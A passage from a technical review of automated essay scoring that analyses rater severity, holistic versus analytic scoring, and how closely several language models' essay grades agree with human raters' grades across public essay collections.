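| Story 2 | .57 (.71) | .81 (.82) | .59 (.70) | .49 (.52) |
| Email 1 | .68 (.80) | .78 (.79) | .76 (.78) | .78 (.80) |
| Email 2 | .87 (.91) | .92 (.92) | .95 (.95) | .94 (.95) |
| Average | .70 (.80) | .80 (.81) | .75 (.79) | .76 (.78) |

The advantage of trait scores almost disappears once the difference between the raters' averages is removed. Task completion remains clearly more consistent than the holistic score only on the second story, while the holistic score becomes more consistent on the first story and, barely, on the first email. The raters ranked essays about equally well under both formats, but one scored more generously than the other under holistic scoring. In the Rasch analysis, their severity differed by 0.61 logits for holistic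 scoring and 0.08 for analytic scoring.

That gap is larger than test designers allow for automated graders, whose SMD limit is .15. If the more generous rater were an automated grader and the other rater were the reference, the holistic SMD would be between .30 and .71 on the four tasks.

The two raters seem to have disagreed about how to get from the traits to an overall score. On three of the four tasks, the harsher rater's average holistic score was lower than that rater's average for any of the three traits. The other rater's average holistic score was higher than any of that rater's own trait averages on three tasks. Weighting the traits differently can't produce either result, because a weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest trait scores.

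A scoring cap could explain the harsher rater's low scores. The instructions for the first story limit a student who describes only three of the four pictures to a 3, however good the language. If the harsher rater, who also prepared the language models for the study, applied this cap strictly and the other rater did not, their holistic scores would differ even where their trait scores matched. Jiao and colleagues did not test this.

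Differences in rater severity explain only part of ICNALE GRA's holistic advantage. Bannò and colleagues also correlated individual raters' rankings with a reference built from 12 selected raters. The average correlation was .79 for the holistic score, .74 to .77 for the language and content traits, and .72 and .69 for the two attitude traits. Raters' rankings therefore matched the reference slightly better on overall quality than on most traits, and clearly better than on involvement. This leaves little conflict with the adjusted AP Chinese figures.

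Other differences between the datasets explain less than one might expect:

- **Rater quality** affects how much people agree, but not which score they agree on most. Bannò and colleagues kept only the raters whose scores fitted a Rasch model acceptably on all eleven scales, which left 12 of the 80. Alpha nearly doubled to .579 for the holistic score and rose to between .409 and .542 for the traits, so the holistic score was still highest.
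- **Trait definitions** probably matter for the attitude traits, since it is hard to say what counts as involvement in an essay. Task completion is more concrete, particularly when raters can count pictures. Yet on the first story, where the counting rule is known to apply, agreement on task completion was the lowest of the four tasks.
- **The scale** is an unlikely explanation. ICNALE GRA's holistic scale is finer than its trait scales, but the trait scales allow half points and so already have 21 levels.
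- **Sample size** is a serious limit on the AP Chinese result. With 30 essays per task, a correlation of .70 has a 95% confidence interval from about .45 to .85. The same 30 students also wrote all four sets of essays and the same two people scored them, so a result that appears on every task may still reflect one rater's habits.

### The order of scoring

ICNALE GRA's raters gave the holistic score first, which may have influenced their trait scores. If two raters agree that an essay is good and this impression influences all their trait scores, they will appear to agree about involvement or logic when they mostly agree about overall quality. Agreement on the traits might have been lower if different people had scored them. Uchida reports a correlation of .9988 between the holistic and analytic scores, so the average of the traits ranked the essays almost exactly as the holistic score did.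 A correlation that high is plausible only for scores averaged over many raters. Jiao and colleagues do not specify the order in which their human raters gave the scores.

Singer and LeMahieu compared different scoring orders directly. When teachers scored holistically first, two readers' scores on individual traits were within one point of each other 91% to 100% of the time. Among teachers who scored only traits, the range was 87% to 95%. This is consistent with the idea that giving a holistic score first makes trait scores more consistent, but the teachers who scored only traits were a different group working three months later. Agreement within one point is also a weak test. If two raters each assign scores at random, giving a quarter of papers a 2, half a 3 and a quarter a 4, they will be within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

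Teachers who scored the traits first gave higher scores on everything except conventions. They averaged 3.22 for ideas, compared with 2.89 for teachers who gave the holistic score first. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that going trait by trait leads raters to keep looking for evidence of merit. But the teachers who scored only traits also went trait by trait, and they averaged 2.88. A simpler explanation is that the traits-first group, which had only six teachers, happened to be lenient. The significance tests used the 257 papers as the sample and did not account for the small number of raters.

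Scoring order also affects the other comparisons. Lin and Xiao's raters had already read all 300 essays once when they began analytic scoring, so familiarity with the essays could explain the composite's .02 advantage.

### What one reference score hides

Gaudeau (2025) argues in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* that a single reference score discards information about how far the raters agreed. Suppose three raters give one essay 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 3 and 5. Both essays get a reference score of 3, so a machine that gives both a 3 appears perfectly accurate, even though its score for the second essay matches only one of the three raters.

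Gaudeau proposes a confidence score based on the variance of the raters' scores:

$$C = \frac{\sigma^2_{\max}-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2_{\max}}$$

The maximum variance for three raters on a 1-to-5 scale is about 3.6, reached when two raters choose one end of the scale and the third chooses the other. The first essay's scores have no variance, so its confidence is 1. The second essay's scores have a variance of 2.67, so its confidence is .25. Researchers could use this confidence measure to check whether a machine's errors occur mostly on essays that human raters also disagree about.

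With two or three raters, though, the variance in an essay's scores is a rough guide to how disputed the essay is. Raters can agree by chance, and a low third score may come from a rater who is harsh on every essay. Subtracting each rater's average severity before calculating the variance would help separate unusual raters from disputed essays.

Gaudeau lists five public collections of English essays with trait scores, and only ICNALE GRA has more than three raters per essay. In ASAP++, the largest collection, a single person gave the trait scores for six of the eight tasks, so human agreement on those scores can't be calculated. Any severity in that person's scoring also affects the reference scores that automated scores are compared with.

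Some procedures also make raters appear to agree more than they did. In Singer and LeMahieu's study, when the first two readers differed by more than one point, a third reader's score replaced whichever original score was the outlier. The raters of ICLE++, another of Gaudeau's five collections, resolved disagreements through discussion. Both methods may improve the final score, but agreement calculated afterwards is a poor measure of how consistently people score on their own.

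Averaging human raters' scores can change a machine's measured offset. The two AP Chinese raters' holistic averages were about 0.4 points apart. A machine whose average fell halfway between them would be about 0.2 points above one rater, about 0.2 below the other, and equal to their mean. Adding a third rater's scores to that mean could change the offset again.

### Human disagreement limits measured agreement

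Random error in the reference score also lowers the correlation that a machine can achieve. If the reliability of one rater's score is $\alpha$, a perfect grader's expected correlation with the average of *k* raters is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}}$$

The expression under the root is the reliability of the average. The table applies it to ICNALE GRA, using Krippendorff's alpha for all 80 raters to approximate the reliability of a single score.

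| Score | Alpha | Maximum with 1 rater | With 2 raters | With 80 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | .297 | .54 | .68 | .99 |
| Accuracy | .278 | .53 | .66 | .98 |
| Logicality | .237 | .49 | .62 | .98 |
| Involvement | .172 | .41 | .54 | .97 |

The approximation fits Bannò and colleagues' data. For their 12 selected raters, the formula predicts a correlation between one rater's scores and the true scores of .76 for the holistic score and .64 for involvement. When Bannò and colleagues picked one of these raters at random for each essay, the correlations with the reference were .775 and .644.

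If the reference scores came from two typical ICNALE GRA raters, a machine that judged every trait perfectly would appear worse at involvement than at overall quality, with correlations of about .54 and .68. With all 80 raters, the gap nearly disappears, although the individual raters disagree just as much. A lower correlation on one trait is evidence that the machine judges that trait less well only if the reference scores for the traits are about equally reliable.

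Random disagreement also makes an estimated offset less precise. Scoring more essays reduces that uncertainty, but having the same raters score more essays won't correct for their severity. A large collection with two raters can therefore give a precise estimate of how a machine compares with those two people but a poor estimate of how it compares with raters in general.

Low human agreement also makes the second Williamson criterion easier to meet. On language use in the second AP Chinese story, the two raters' QWK was only .49, so a machine could meet it with a QWK of .39.

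## Tests on public essay collections

Public essay collections let researchers test a grader on thousands of essays that people have already scored. Kucia and colleagues used three collections to compare holistic and analytic scoring by five language models. All the holistic scores came from one collection and all the trait scores came from the other two, which weakens most of the study's conclusions about scoring format.

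### Three collections and five models

| | ASAP 2.0 | ELLIPSE | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores used | one holistic score | six traits | three traits |
| Scale | 1 to 6, whole points | 1 to 5, half points | 1 to 5, half points |
| Essays | 24,728 | 6,482 | 8,487 |
| Average length | 363 words | 428 words | 329 words |
| Writers | US students, grades 6–10 | English learners in US schools, grades 8–12 | mostly US students, with some Korean undergraduates and other Asian learners |

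The human scores in the two analytic collections have different origins. For *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, Crossley, Tian and colleagues recruited 26 raters who had taught English as a second language. Two raters scored each essay and discussed any scores that were more than a point apart. The raters differed greatly in severity, but they received essays at random, so no group of writers had only harsh raters. Crossley and colleagues then removed 2,408 of the original 8,890 essays because their scores fitted a Rasch model badly. Uneven essays, such as one with excellent vocabulary and terrible punctuation, can fit such a model badly, so ELLIPSE may contain a smaller share of them than an ordinary class would produce.

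Yoo, Han and colleagues (2025) built the DREsS collection for research on learners of English, but American school students wrote about 70% of the essays that Kucia and colleagues took from it. These essays come from ASAP, an older collection, and its extension ASAP++. Yoo and colleagues combined the older trait scores into content, organisation and language, and rescaled them to 1 to 5. Different endpoints would change a machine's offset without changing its correlation with the human scores, so the DREsS offsets depend partly on this choice. The Korean essays, just under a quarter of the total, each have scores from a single instructor.

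The five models were Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in two (20 and 120 billion). All are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Each model scored the essays once with the short prompt described earlier and once with the full rubric. Neither prompt included scored examples, and the settings minimised random variation between runs.

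Kucia and colleagues write that the models scored each trait independently, but the short prompt they print lists all of a collection's traits together. A model may therefore have given all six ELLIPSE scores in one answer, and the earlier scores could have influenced the later ones.

### Agreement and offset by trait

The table shows the short-prompt results for Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate of the five models. The last column is an estimate calculated from the other columns with the earlier QWK formula.

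| Collection and trait | QWK | Offset | Human SD | Model SD | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE cohesion | .57 | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.56 | .59 |
| ELLIPSE syntax | .41 | −0.48 | 0.66 | 0.56 | .55 |
| ELLIPSE vocabulary | .28 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0.47 | .44 |
| ELLIPSE phraseology | .25 | −0.74 | 0.66 | 0.49 | .47 |
| ELLIPSE conventions | .22 | −1.05 | 0.67 | 0.60 | .52 |
| ELLIPSE grammar | .20 | −1.04 | 0.69 | 0.54 | .50 |
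| DREsS language | .46 | −0.50 | 0.79 | 0.72 | .56 |
| DREsS organisation | .39 | −0.24 | 0.93 | 0.76 | .42 |
| DREsS content | .39 | +0.18 | 0.99 | 0.70 | .42 |

On ELLIPSE, QWK is almost two-thirds lower for grammar than for cohesion, but the implied correlation is only .09 lower (.50 versus .59), so most of the difference in QWK comes from the offset. The model ranked essays slightly more accurately on grammar and conventions than on vocabulary and phraseology, although its QWKs for grammar and conventions were the lowest.

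In the earlier calculations for DREsS, language has the largest offset but also the highest QWK, while content has a small offset and low agreement. A school that used QWK to decide which trait most needs adjusting would pick content or organisation, where subtracting the average error would help very little.

Unreliable human scores probably do not explain the low QWK on grammar. Before any discussion, the ELLIPSE raters' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was .59 for grammar, the highest of the six traits. Agreement was lowest for vocabulary, at .52, and the model's implied correlation is also lowest for that trait.

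The human averages on ELLIPSE were also very similar across traits, ranging from 3.04 for syntax to 3.24 for vocabulary in Crossley and colleagues' Rasch analysis. The model's offsets for cohesion and conventions differ by 0.93 points, so its averages for these two traits must have been at least 0.7 points apart. As in the earlier DREsS example, the model's scores would indicate a weakness, here in spelling and punctuation, that the human raters did not see.

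Kucia and colleagues conclude that lower-order traits are scored more harshly, and in both collections every lower-order trait has a more negative offset than every higher-order one. But the division into two groups is coarse. Content and organisation, both higher-order, differ by 0.42 points on DREsS, while organisation and language differ by only 0.26. On ELLIPSE, the offset for syntax is closer to the one for cohesion than to the one for conventions. The offsets look more like a gradient, and are largest for traits where a rater can count mistakes. The evidence for the grouping is also thin, since ELLIPSE has only one higher-order trait and DREsS only one lower-order trait.

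The cause of the harshness is unknown. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model concentrates on formal correctness, while people forgive errors that don't obscure the meaning. They also point out that the prompt didn't include the writers' age or first language, so the model may have judged the essays against the English of an educated native speaker. The ELLIPSE raters had no background information about the writers either, but they had practised on similar essays until they agreed reasonably well. They would have learned what a typical learner's essay looks like from that practice, which the model didn't have.

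### Is agreement better under holistic scoring?

Kucia and colleagues conclude that language models agree with people more closely on holistic scores than on trait scores. The table gives the short-prompt results for all five models, with the offset in brackets. The ELLIPSE and DREsS figures are averages over traits.

| Model | ASAP 2.0 (holistic) | ELLIPSE (traits) | DREsS (traits) |
|---|---|---|---|
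| Llama 3.1 70B | .53 (−0.39) | .32 (−0.66) | .41 (−0.19) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | .50 (−0.62) | .20 (−1.06) | .37 (−0.39) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .37 (−0.66) | .18 (−1.04) | .27 (−0.64) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .12 (−1.47) | .07 (−1.57) | .09 (−1.33) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .14 (−1.45) | .08 (−1.39) | .12 (−1.11) |

Every model has its highest QWK on ASAP 2.0, but the collections differ in their essays, writers, scales and human raters as well as in scoring format, and any of these differences could have raised or lowered agreement. For example, ASAP 2.0 scores depend heavily on essay length, which makes the human score easier for any grader to predict. The comparison also sets one holistic QWK against an average of trait QWKs, although a composite of the traits might have agreed with human scores better than the separate traits did.

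Offsets account for much of the difference in Llama 3.1 70B's QWK between ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE. Removing each offset with the earlier formula would give a QWK of about .59 on ASAP 2.0, .50 on ELLIPSE and .46 on DREsS. This would shrink the gap between ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE from .21 to .09 but leave the gap between ASAP 2.0 and DREsS at about .12. Even before this adjustment, the model agreed with people slightly better on ELLIPSE cohesion (.57) than on the holistic score (.53).

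The best holistic result, a QWK of .60 with an offset of −0.05, required the full rubric, so holistic scoring alone did not produce the near-zero offset.

The GPT-OSS models are a clearer counterexample. With the short prompt, both scored essays almost a point and a half too low on the holistic task. Trait offsets can cancel in an overall score, as in the earlier DREsS example, but they don't have to, and a model that scores every trait too low will also score too low overall. In points, all five models were harsher on the holistic ASAP 2.0 scores than on the DREsS traits on average, though ASAP 2.0's six-point scale also leaves more room for large errors.

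A second test of the GPT-OSS models shows that similar QWKs can accompany very different offsets. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays, using a prompt that contained the official rubric. GPT-OSS 20B reached a QWK of .27, almost the same as the .26 that Kucia and colleagues found with the full rubric. Its offset was −0.49 in the new test and −1.11 in the earlier one. Rangel and Davalos describe their GPT-OSS results as a close replication, which is true of the QWK but not of the offset. A school that used either offset to correct its scores could have been wrong by more than half a point.

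On ASAP 2.0, Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt matched the human score on 17.4% of essays, with an average error of 0.73 points. Whole-number scores can't produce both figures, because every mismatch would be at least one point and the average error would be at least 0.83. The model probably gave some half points despite an instruction to use whole ones. Part of the rise in exact agreement to 47% with the full rubric may therefore come from the model using whole numbers more often.

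Crossley and colleagues' raters also gave every ELLIPSE essay an overall score. Kucia and colleagues could have avoided much of the confounding by also testing the models on that score, which would have kept the essays, writers, scale and raters the same.

### Six models on ASAP and DREsS

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested six models on three sets of essays. ASAP Task 1 contains 1,783 persuasive letters about computers, with holistic scores from 1 to 6. ASAP Task 7 contains 1,569 stories about patience, with four trait scores that add up to a total from 0 to 12. The third set contains 1,917 of the Korean undergraduates' essays from DREsS, with total scores from 3 to 15. The models gave a single score for each Task 1 essay, and trait scores plus an overall score for each essay in the other two sets. Mathew and colleagues measured agreement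 on the overall scores. Nearly all these essays are also in the DREsS data that Kucia and colleagues used, so the two studies are less independent than they appear.

The table gives QWK first, then correlation. The ASAP figures compare each model with the first of the two human raters. The paper calls GPT-4.1 "GPT-4" and GPT-5 mini "GPT-5".

| Rater | Task 1 | Task 7 | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | .72 / .72 | .72 / .72 | none |
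| Llama 2 70B | .28 / .54 | .17 / .40 | .12 / .45 |
| Llama 3 70B | .30 / .57 | .19 / .49 | .19 / .32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .15 / .47 | .14 / .42 | .34 / .46 |
| GPT-3.5 | .01 / .12 | .04 / .22 | .20 / .34 |
| GPT-4.1 | .21 / .42 | .15 / .39 | .32 / .41 |
| GPT-5 mini | .14 / .34 | .16 / .31 | .19 / .36 |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that the models agree weakly with human raters. The two human raters' QWK and correlation are both .72, and the two measures are equal when raters use the scale in the same way. No model comes near .72 on either measure, but the models ranked essays considerably better than their QWKs suggest. On Task 1, every model's correlation is at least 1.9 times its QWK.

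The gap between Llama 3's correlation of .57 and its QWK of .30 suggests that its scores are offset from the human scores. Score compression alone would explain the gap only if the model's scores had less than a third of the human spread. Llama 3's average error on Task 1 was about 1.25 points, compared with about 0.35 between the two human raters. Mathew and colleagues do not report average offsets, but their plots show Llama 3 scoring below the human rater at most score levels.

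These results also weaken the case for a holistic advantage. Four of the six models had a higher QWK on the DREsS total, which uses an analytic rubric, than on the holistic Task 1, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 did better on Task 1. Like Kucia and colleagues' comparison, this one changes the essays and raters along with the rubric format, but the result differs for most models.

In mid-2024, Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score some of the Korean essays without examples. Its QWK was .31 for content, .32 for organisation and .23 for language. Language therefore had the lowest agreement, whereas it had the highest in Kucia and colleagues' results for the wider DREsS collection. Yoo and colleagues did not report offsets, so agreement on language may have been low because GPT-4o scored it especially harshly or because it ranked the essays especially badly on that trait.

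Mathew and colleagues also told the models the students' school grade, which is relevant to the idea that models score harshly because they don't know who wrote the essay. On Task 1, Llama 3's QWK stayed at .30 and GPT-4.1's went from .21 to .20. The largest improvement was for Llama 2 on Task 7, from .17 to .36. Not knowing the writer's age therefore doesn't generally explain the harshness, although first language could still matter.

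Adding two scored essays to the prompt helped more often. Llama 3's QWK on Task 1 rose from .30 to .43, but its correlation rose only from .57 to .60, so the examples mainly changed how the model used the scale.

The models' written explanations give some indication of how they weight traits in their overall scores. Mathew and colleagues counted praise and criticism of each trait and trained a second program to predict the model's score from the counts. On Task 7, criticism of conventions best predicted GPT-3.5's scores, and praise of ideas best predicted GPT-4.1's. These are associations, and a model's explanation may leave out what determined its score. On DREsS, the models praised content most often and criticized language most often. This fits the positive content offset and negative language offset that Kucia and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 70B.

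### Score compression

Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores had a smaller standard deviation than human scores on every trait. With the short prompt, the ratio of model to human standard deviation ranged from .71 for DREsS content to .91 for DREsS language. Mathew and colleagues describe compression in another way, reporting that models score weak essays higher than people do and strong essays lower, and that the model score minus the human score falls roughly linearly as the human score rises.

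This second pattern would appear even without compression. If the relationship between the two sets of scores is a straight line, the average difference between machine and human for essays with human score *h* is

$$\text{offset}+\left(r\,\frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_h}-1\right)(h-\bar h)$$

Suppose a second human rater has the same average and spread as the first and correlates with the first at .72, as on ASAP. The bracket is then −.28. If the first rater scores essays two points above average, the second scores them 0.56 points lower on average, and if the first scores them two points below average, the second scores them 0.56 points higher. This happens because some of the first rater's extreme scores were partly luck that the second rater didn't repeat, not because the second rater avoids extreme scores.

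The distribution of scores is better evidence, and it shows compression. In Rangel and Davalos's test, 97% of the open-weight models' scores were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The median model's scores had 62% of the human spread. Essays with a human score of 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays with a 1 got 2.15.

The formula roughly estimates how much of the two-point shortfall at the top is due to compression. Human scores in the sample averaged 2.94, and the median correlation between models and people was .53. A model with that correlation, the full human spread and no offset would give essays that people scored 6 an average of about 4.6. Correcting the spread would therefore leave most of the shortfall, because the models often fail to identify the essays people consider outstanding. The estimate is loose because only ten essays in the sample had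 a 6.

Stretching Llama 3.1 70B's scores for DREsS content to the human spread would hardly change QWK, but it would raise the average squared error, with the offset removed, from about 0.88 to 1.13, because stretching also enlarges the model's mistakes. Whether compression is a fault therefore depends on how the scores are used. A school that wants the smallest typical error may prefer compressed scores, but they would be a serious problem for one that gives a prize for essays scored 5 or 6. The median model in Rangel and Davalos's test gave the matching score to only 3% of such essays.

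Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, resembled the invented grader C. Its offset in the same test was −0.01, but its QWK was only .49, and its scores clustered in the middle like the others'.

### Essay length and minor errors

Mathew and colleagues found that models tend to score short, underdeveloped essays leniently. In Kucia and colleagues' results, the relationship between length and score differs between collections. The table gives their correlations between score and word count, with rough estimates, calculated from the published standard deviations, of the difference in points associated with an extra 150 words.

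| Collection | Correlation, human | Correlation, Llama 3.1 70B | Points per 150 words, human | Points per 150 words, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | .71 | .47 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| DREsS | .37 | .39 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| ELLIPSE | .18 | .33 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

On ASAP 2.0, the model's scores rose with length about half as fast as the human scores, so it was relatively generous to short essays. On DREsS, the two rose at about the same rate. On ELLIPSE, the model's scores rose slightly faster than the human scores. The ELLIPSE rubric covers command of English and has no trait for the development of ideas, which may be why length mattered so little to its human raters. The model's leniency toward short essays therefore varied with the collection and rubric, and a school can't assume that it applies to its own essays.

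Mathew and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on essays with low human scores, which were usually short. The formula above shows that models would overrate such essays somewhat even if length had no effect. Rangel and Davalos tested the effect of length more directly by grouping essays by length. The median model scored the shortest fifth of their ASAP 2.0 sample (at most 234 words) 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth (at least 478 words) 0.78 points too low. All 18 open-weight models showed the same trend, so an average offset near zero can hide opposite errors on short and long essays.

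Researchers disagree about whether the human raters or the models are right. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model follows the rubric's content criteria more closely and avoids the human habit of mistaking length for quality. But longer essays often develop their ideas further, and some rubrics award higher scores for development. The rubric for ASAP Task 1 runs from "undeveloped" at 1 to "well-developed" at 6, so a model that ignores length may miss development that raters were told to reward. Correlations between scores and word count can't distinguish padding from development.

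Essay length strongly influences QWK. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to convert word counts into scores, ignoring everything else in the text. This method reached a QWK of .69 on the remaining essays, higher than any open-weight model reached with unadjusted scores. Because word count alone can produce a QWK this high, a high QWK on ASAP 2.0 is weak evidence that a grader judges writing well.

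Mathew and colleagues also found that models give lower scores than people to good, well-developed essays with minor errors. They inspected essays with large disagreements and ran a grammar and spelling checker on those with the highest possible human score. It flagged at least one error in every top-scoring essay, most often a spelling mistake, and the models often mentioned such errors in their explanations. This evidence is suggestive, but a model can't score an essay above the maximum, so it can only disagree with a top human score by giving a lower one. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that existing collections can't test whether people forgive small errors when the argument is good. A better test would be to correct the errors in a strong essay and have both people and models score the two versions.

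Earlier work by two of the same researchers supports this. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama gave lower scores than the human raters on Tasks 1 and 7. People tended to give higher scores to longer essays with more connectives regardless of spelling and grammar, while the models seemed to take mistakes into account. Kucia and colleagues' trait scores are stronger evidence because they rate grammar separately from other traits. Llama 3.1 70B scored conventions and grammar about a point lower than people did, and cohesion only slightly lower.

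### Newer models

Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, and the newest models in the studies by Kucia and colleagues and by Mathew and colleagues date from 2025. Later models may have different offsets, and the existing results give little basis for predicting them. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation to the next. For example, Llama 4 Scout's scores agreed less with human scores than Llama 3's did on both ASAP tasks, but more on DREsS.

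Rangel and Davalos's test in November 2026 included many newer models but covered only holistic scores. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, had the highest QWK, at .604. The much older and smaller Llama 3.1 70B reached nearly the same QWK with the full rubric in Kucia and colleagues' study, though the prompts and samples differed. Offsets ranged from −0.49 to +0.28, and 12 of the 18 models scored more harshly than people on average. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 had offsets of −0.04 and +0.28, so a model's severity can't be reliably predicted from that of a closely related model.

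Proprietary models did better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of .748 and its Claude Opus 5.5 reached .734, close to the .745 that Rangel and Davalos cite for two human raters on ASAP 2.0. But the models scored only 50 essays, and the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from .59 to .85. The best current models can plausibly rank and scale holistic scores about as well as a second human rater, but this result doesn't establish whether they still score grammar and conventions a point too low.

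## The same essays scored both ways

Kucia and colleagues could not separate the effect of scoring format from the other differences between their essay collections. When a grader scores the same essays in both formats, the writers and topics can't explain a difference between the formats. If the same people also give the reference scores in both formats, their scoring habits matter less, although a person can be harsher in one format than in the other.

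When the same rater scores an essay both ways, one score can influence the other. Han and Huang (2017), in *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, had ten raters score 36 student essays holistically and waited three weeks before asking for trait scores. No such break is necessary with a language model if each score comes from a separate request, but many studies ask for all the scores in one answer.

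### Ten models on AP Chinese texts

Jiao and colleagues had ten language models score the 120 AP Chinese texts, two stories and two emails from each of 30 students. Like the two human raters, the models scored every text from 0 to 6 overall and separately for task completion, delivery (mainly whether the level of formality suits the situation) and language use.

The table covers the three models that Jiao and colleagues recommend: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each cell lists, in order, the average QWK over four tasks and two human raters, the offset from the two raters' mean, and an estimate of QWK without that offset. All three values are calculated from the published QWKs, means and standard deviations.

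| Score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | .64 / −0.43 / .75 | .70 / −0.14 / .73 | .51 / −0.26 / .56 |
| Task completion | .70 / −0.17 / .72 | .68 / −0.39 / .73 | .51 / −0.20 / .54 |
| Delivery | .62 / −0.45 / .71 | .69 / −0.09 / .73 | .54 / −0.06 / .59 |
| Language use | .44 / −0.76 / .58 | .65 / −0.29 / .68 | .54 / −0.22 / .61 |

Agreement falls under analytic scoring for some traits and models but not others. GPT-4o's scores agreed most with human scores on task completion and least on language use. Claude's QWK varied by only .05, and Gemini's was slightly higher for delivery and language use than for the holistic score. Across all ten models, the average QWK was .51 for the holistic score, .54 for task completion, .49 for delivery and .45 for language use. QWK was lower for delivery than for the holistic score in nine of the ten models, and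 lower for language use in eight.

GPT-4o has a higher QWK on task completion than on the holistic score because its offset is smaller on task completion. Without the offsets, its agreement would be slightly higher on the holistic score (.75) than on task completion (.72). Harshness explains only part of its low agreement on language use, which would still be an estimated .58 without the offset. Claude's adjusted figures are the same as GPT-4o's for the holistic score, task completion and delivery, and .05 lower for language use.

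Jiao and colleagues point out that for the holistic score, on every task at least one model agreed with a human rater better than the two human raters agreed with each other. No model did so for task completion. The two raters differed in severity mainly when they scored holistically, which lowered their QWK and made the models look stronger in that format. With offsets removed on both sides, Claude's agreement is .06 to .10 below human agreement on all four scores.

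GPT-4o's results also show that a holistic offset can be a poor guide to the offsets on individual traits. Its holistic offset was −0.43, but its offset was −0.17 for task completion and −0.76 for language use. Claude had the opposite profile and was harshest on task completion. Its holistic offset (−0.14) was also smaller than the average of its three trait offsets (−0.25), because its holistic scores were slightly above the average of its trait scores, while the human raters' holistic scores were slightly below the average of their trait scores.

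Some of the published figures are probably wrong, most likely because of a copying error. For language use on the second email, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 have identical means, standard deviations and QWKs, and so do DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o1. The error would affect one of the four tasks behind Gemini 1.5 Pro's language-use figures.

### Severity by trait

Jiao and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the holistic scores and to each trait. The zero point in each analysis is the average severity of the twelve raters, ten of them machines, so a model with a severity of zero may still be harsher than both people. On the holistic scale, the two people were at −0.81 and −0.20 logits and GPT-4o was at 0.10. The next table therefore gives each model's severity minus the average of the two human severities. Positive values mean the model was harsher than the human average.

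| Model | Holistic | Task completion | Delivery | Language use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| OpenAI o1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.76 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.75 |

OpenAI's o1 was about equally harsh on every trait, so shifting all its scores by the same amount would correct most of its offset. Correcting GPT-4o this way would leave it too lenient on task completion and too harsh on language use.

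In raw points, seven of the ten models were harsher on language use than on task completion, though for two of them the difference was 0.05 points or less. ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were harsher on task completion. The tendency to mark language down, which Llama 3.1 70B showed on English essays, is therefore common among these models but not universal.

Score compression is mostly absent in this study. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the model's holistic scores had a larger standard deviation than either human rater's. This may be partly because the models had seen scored examples. The instructions for the first story include two sample texts for each score from 0 to 6, which would encourage a model to use the whole scale. The human raters may also have been cautious, since their holistic scores varied less than the Rasch model predicted.

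The instructions limit what the comparison of formats can establish:

- **One answer for all scores.** The models gave the holistic score and the three trait scores together, so each could influence the others.
- **Examples with overall scores only.** Each sample text has a single score and no trait scores. The examples therefore tied the models' holistic scale to the human one more directly than their trait scales.
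- **A mismatched rubric.** The score descriptions for the first story refer to an email, which may have made task completion and delivery harder to judge.

All ten models agreed better on the holistic score with the harsher human rater, who had prepared the models for the study, than with the other rater (an average QWK of .55 against .47). The closer agreement may reflect only that rater's severity, because the models' holistic scores averaged 0.20 points below the harsher rater's and 0.64 points below the other's.

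The results also come from only 30 writers and two human raters, who may be more lenient than AP raters in general. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) warn against using the results to rank the models or pick a best one. The same caution applies to small differences between formats, such as the .03 difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

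### Reliability across tasks and raters

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analysed the same texts with scores from the two people and seven of the models. They asked how well the scores would rank the same students if the tasks and raters were different. Because each student wrote several texts, the analysis can separate disagreement between raters from students doing better on some tasks than others. For one type of task, with $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters, the generalizability coefficient is

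$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{ptr}}{n_t n_r}}$$

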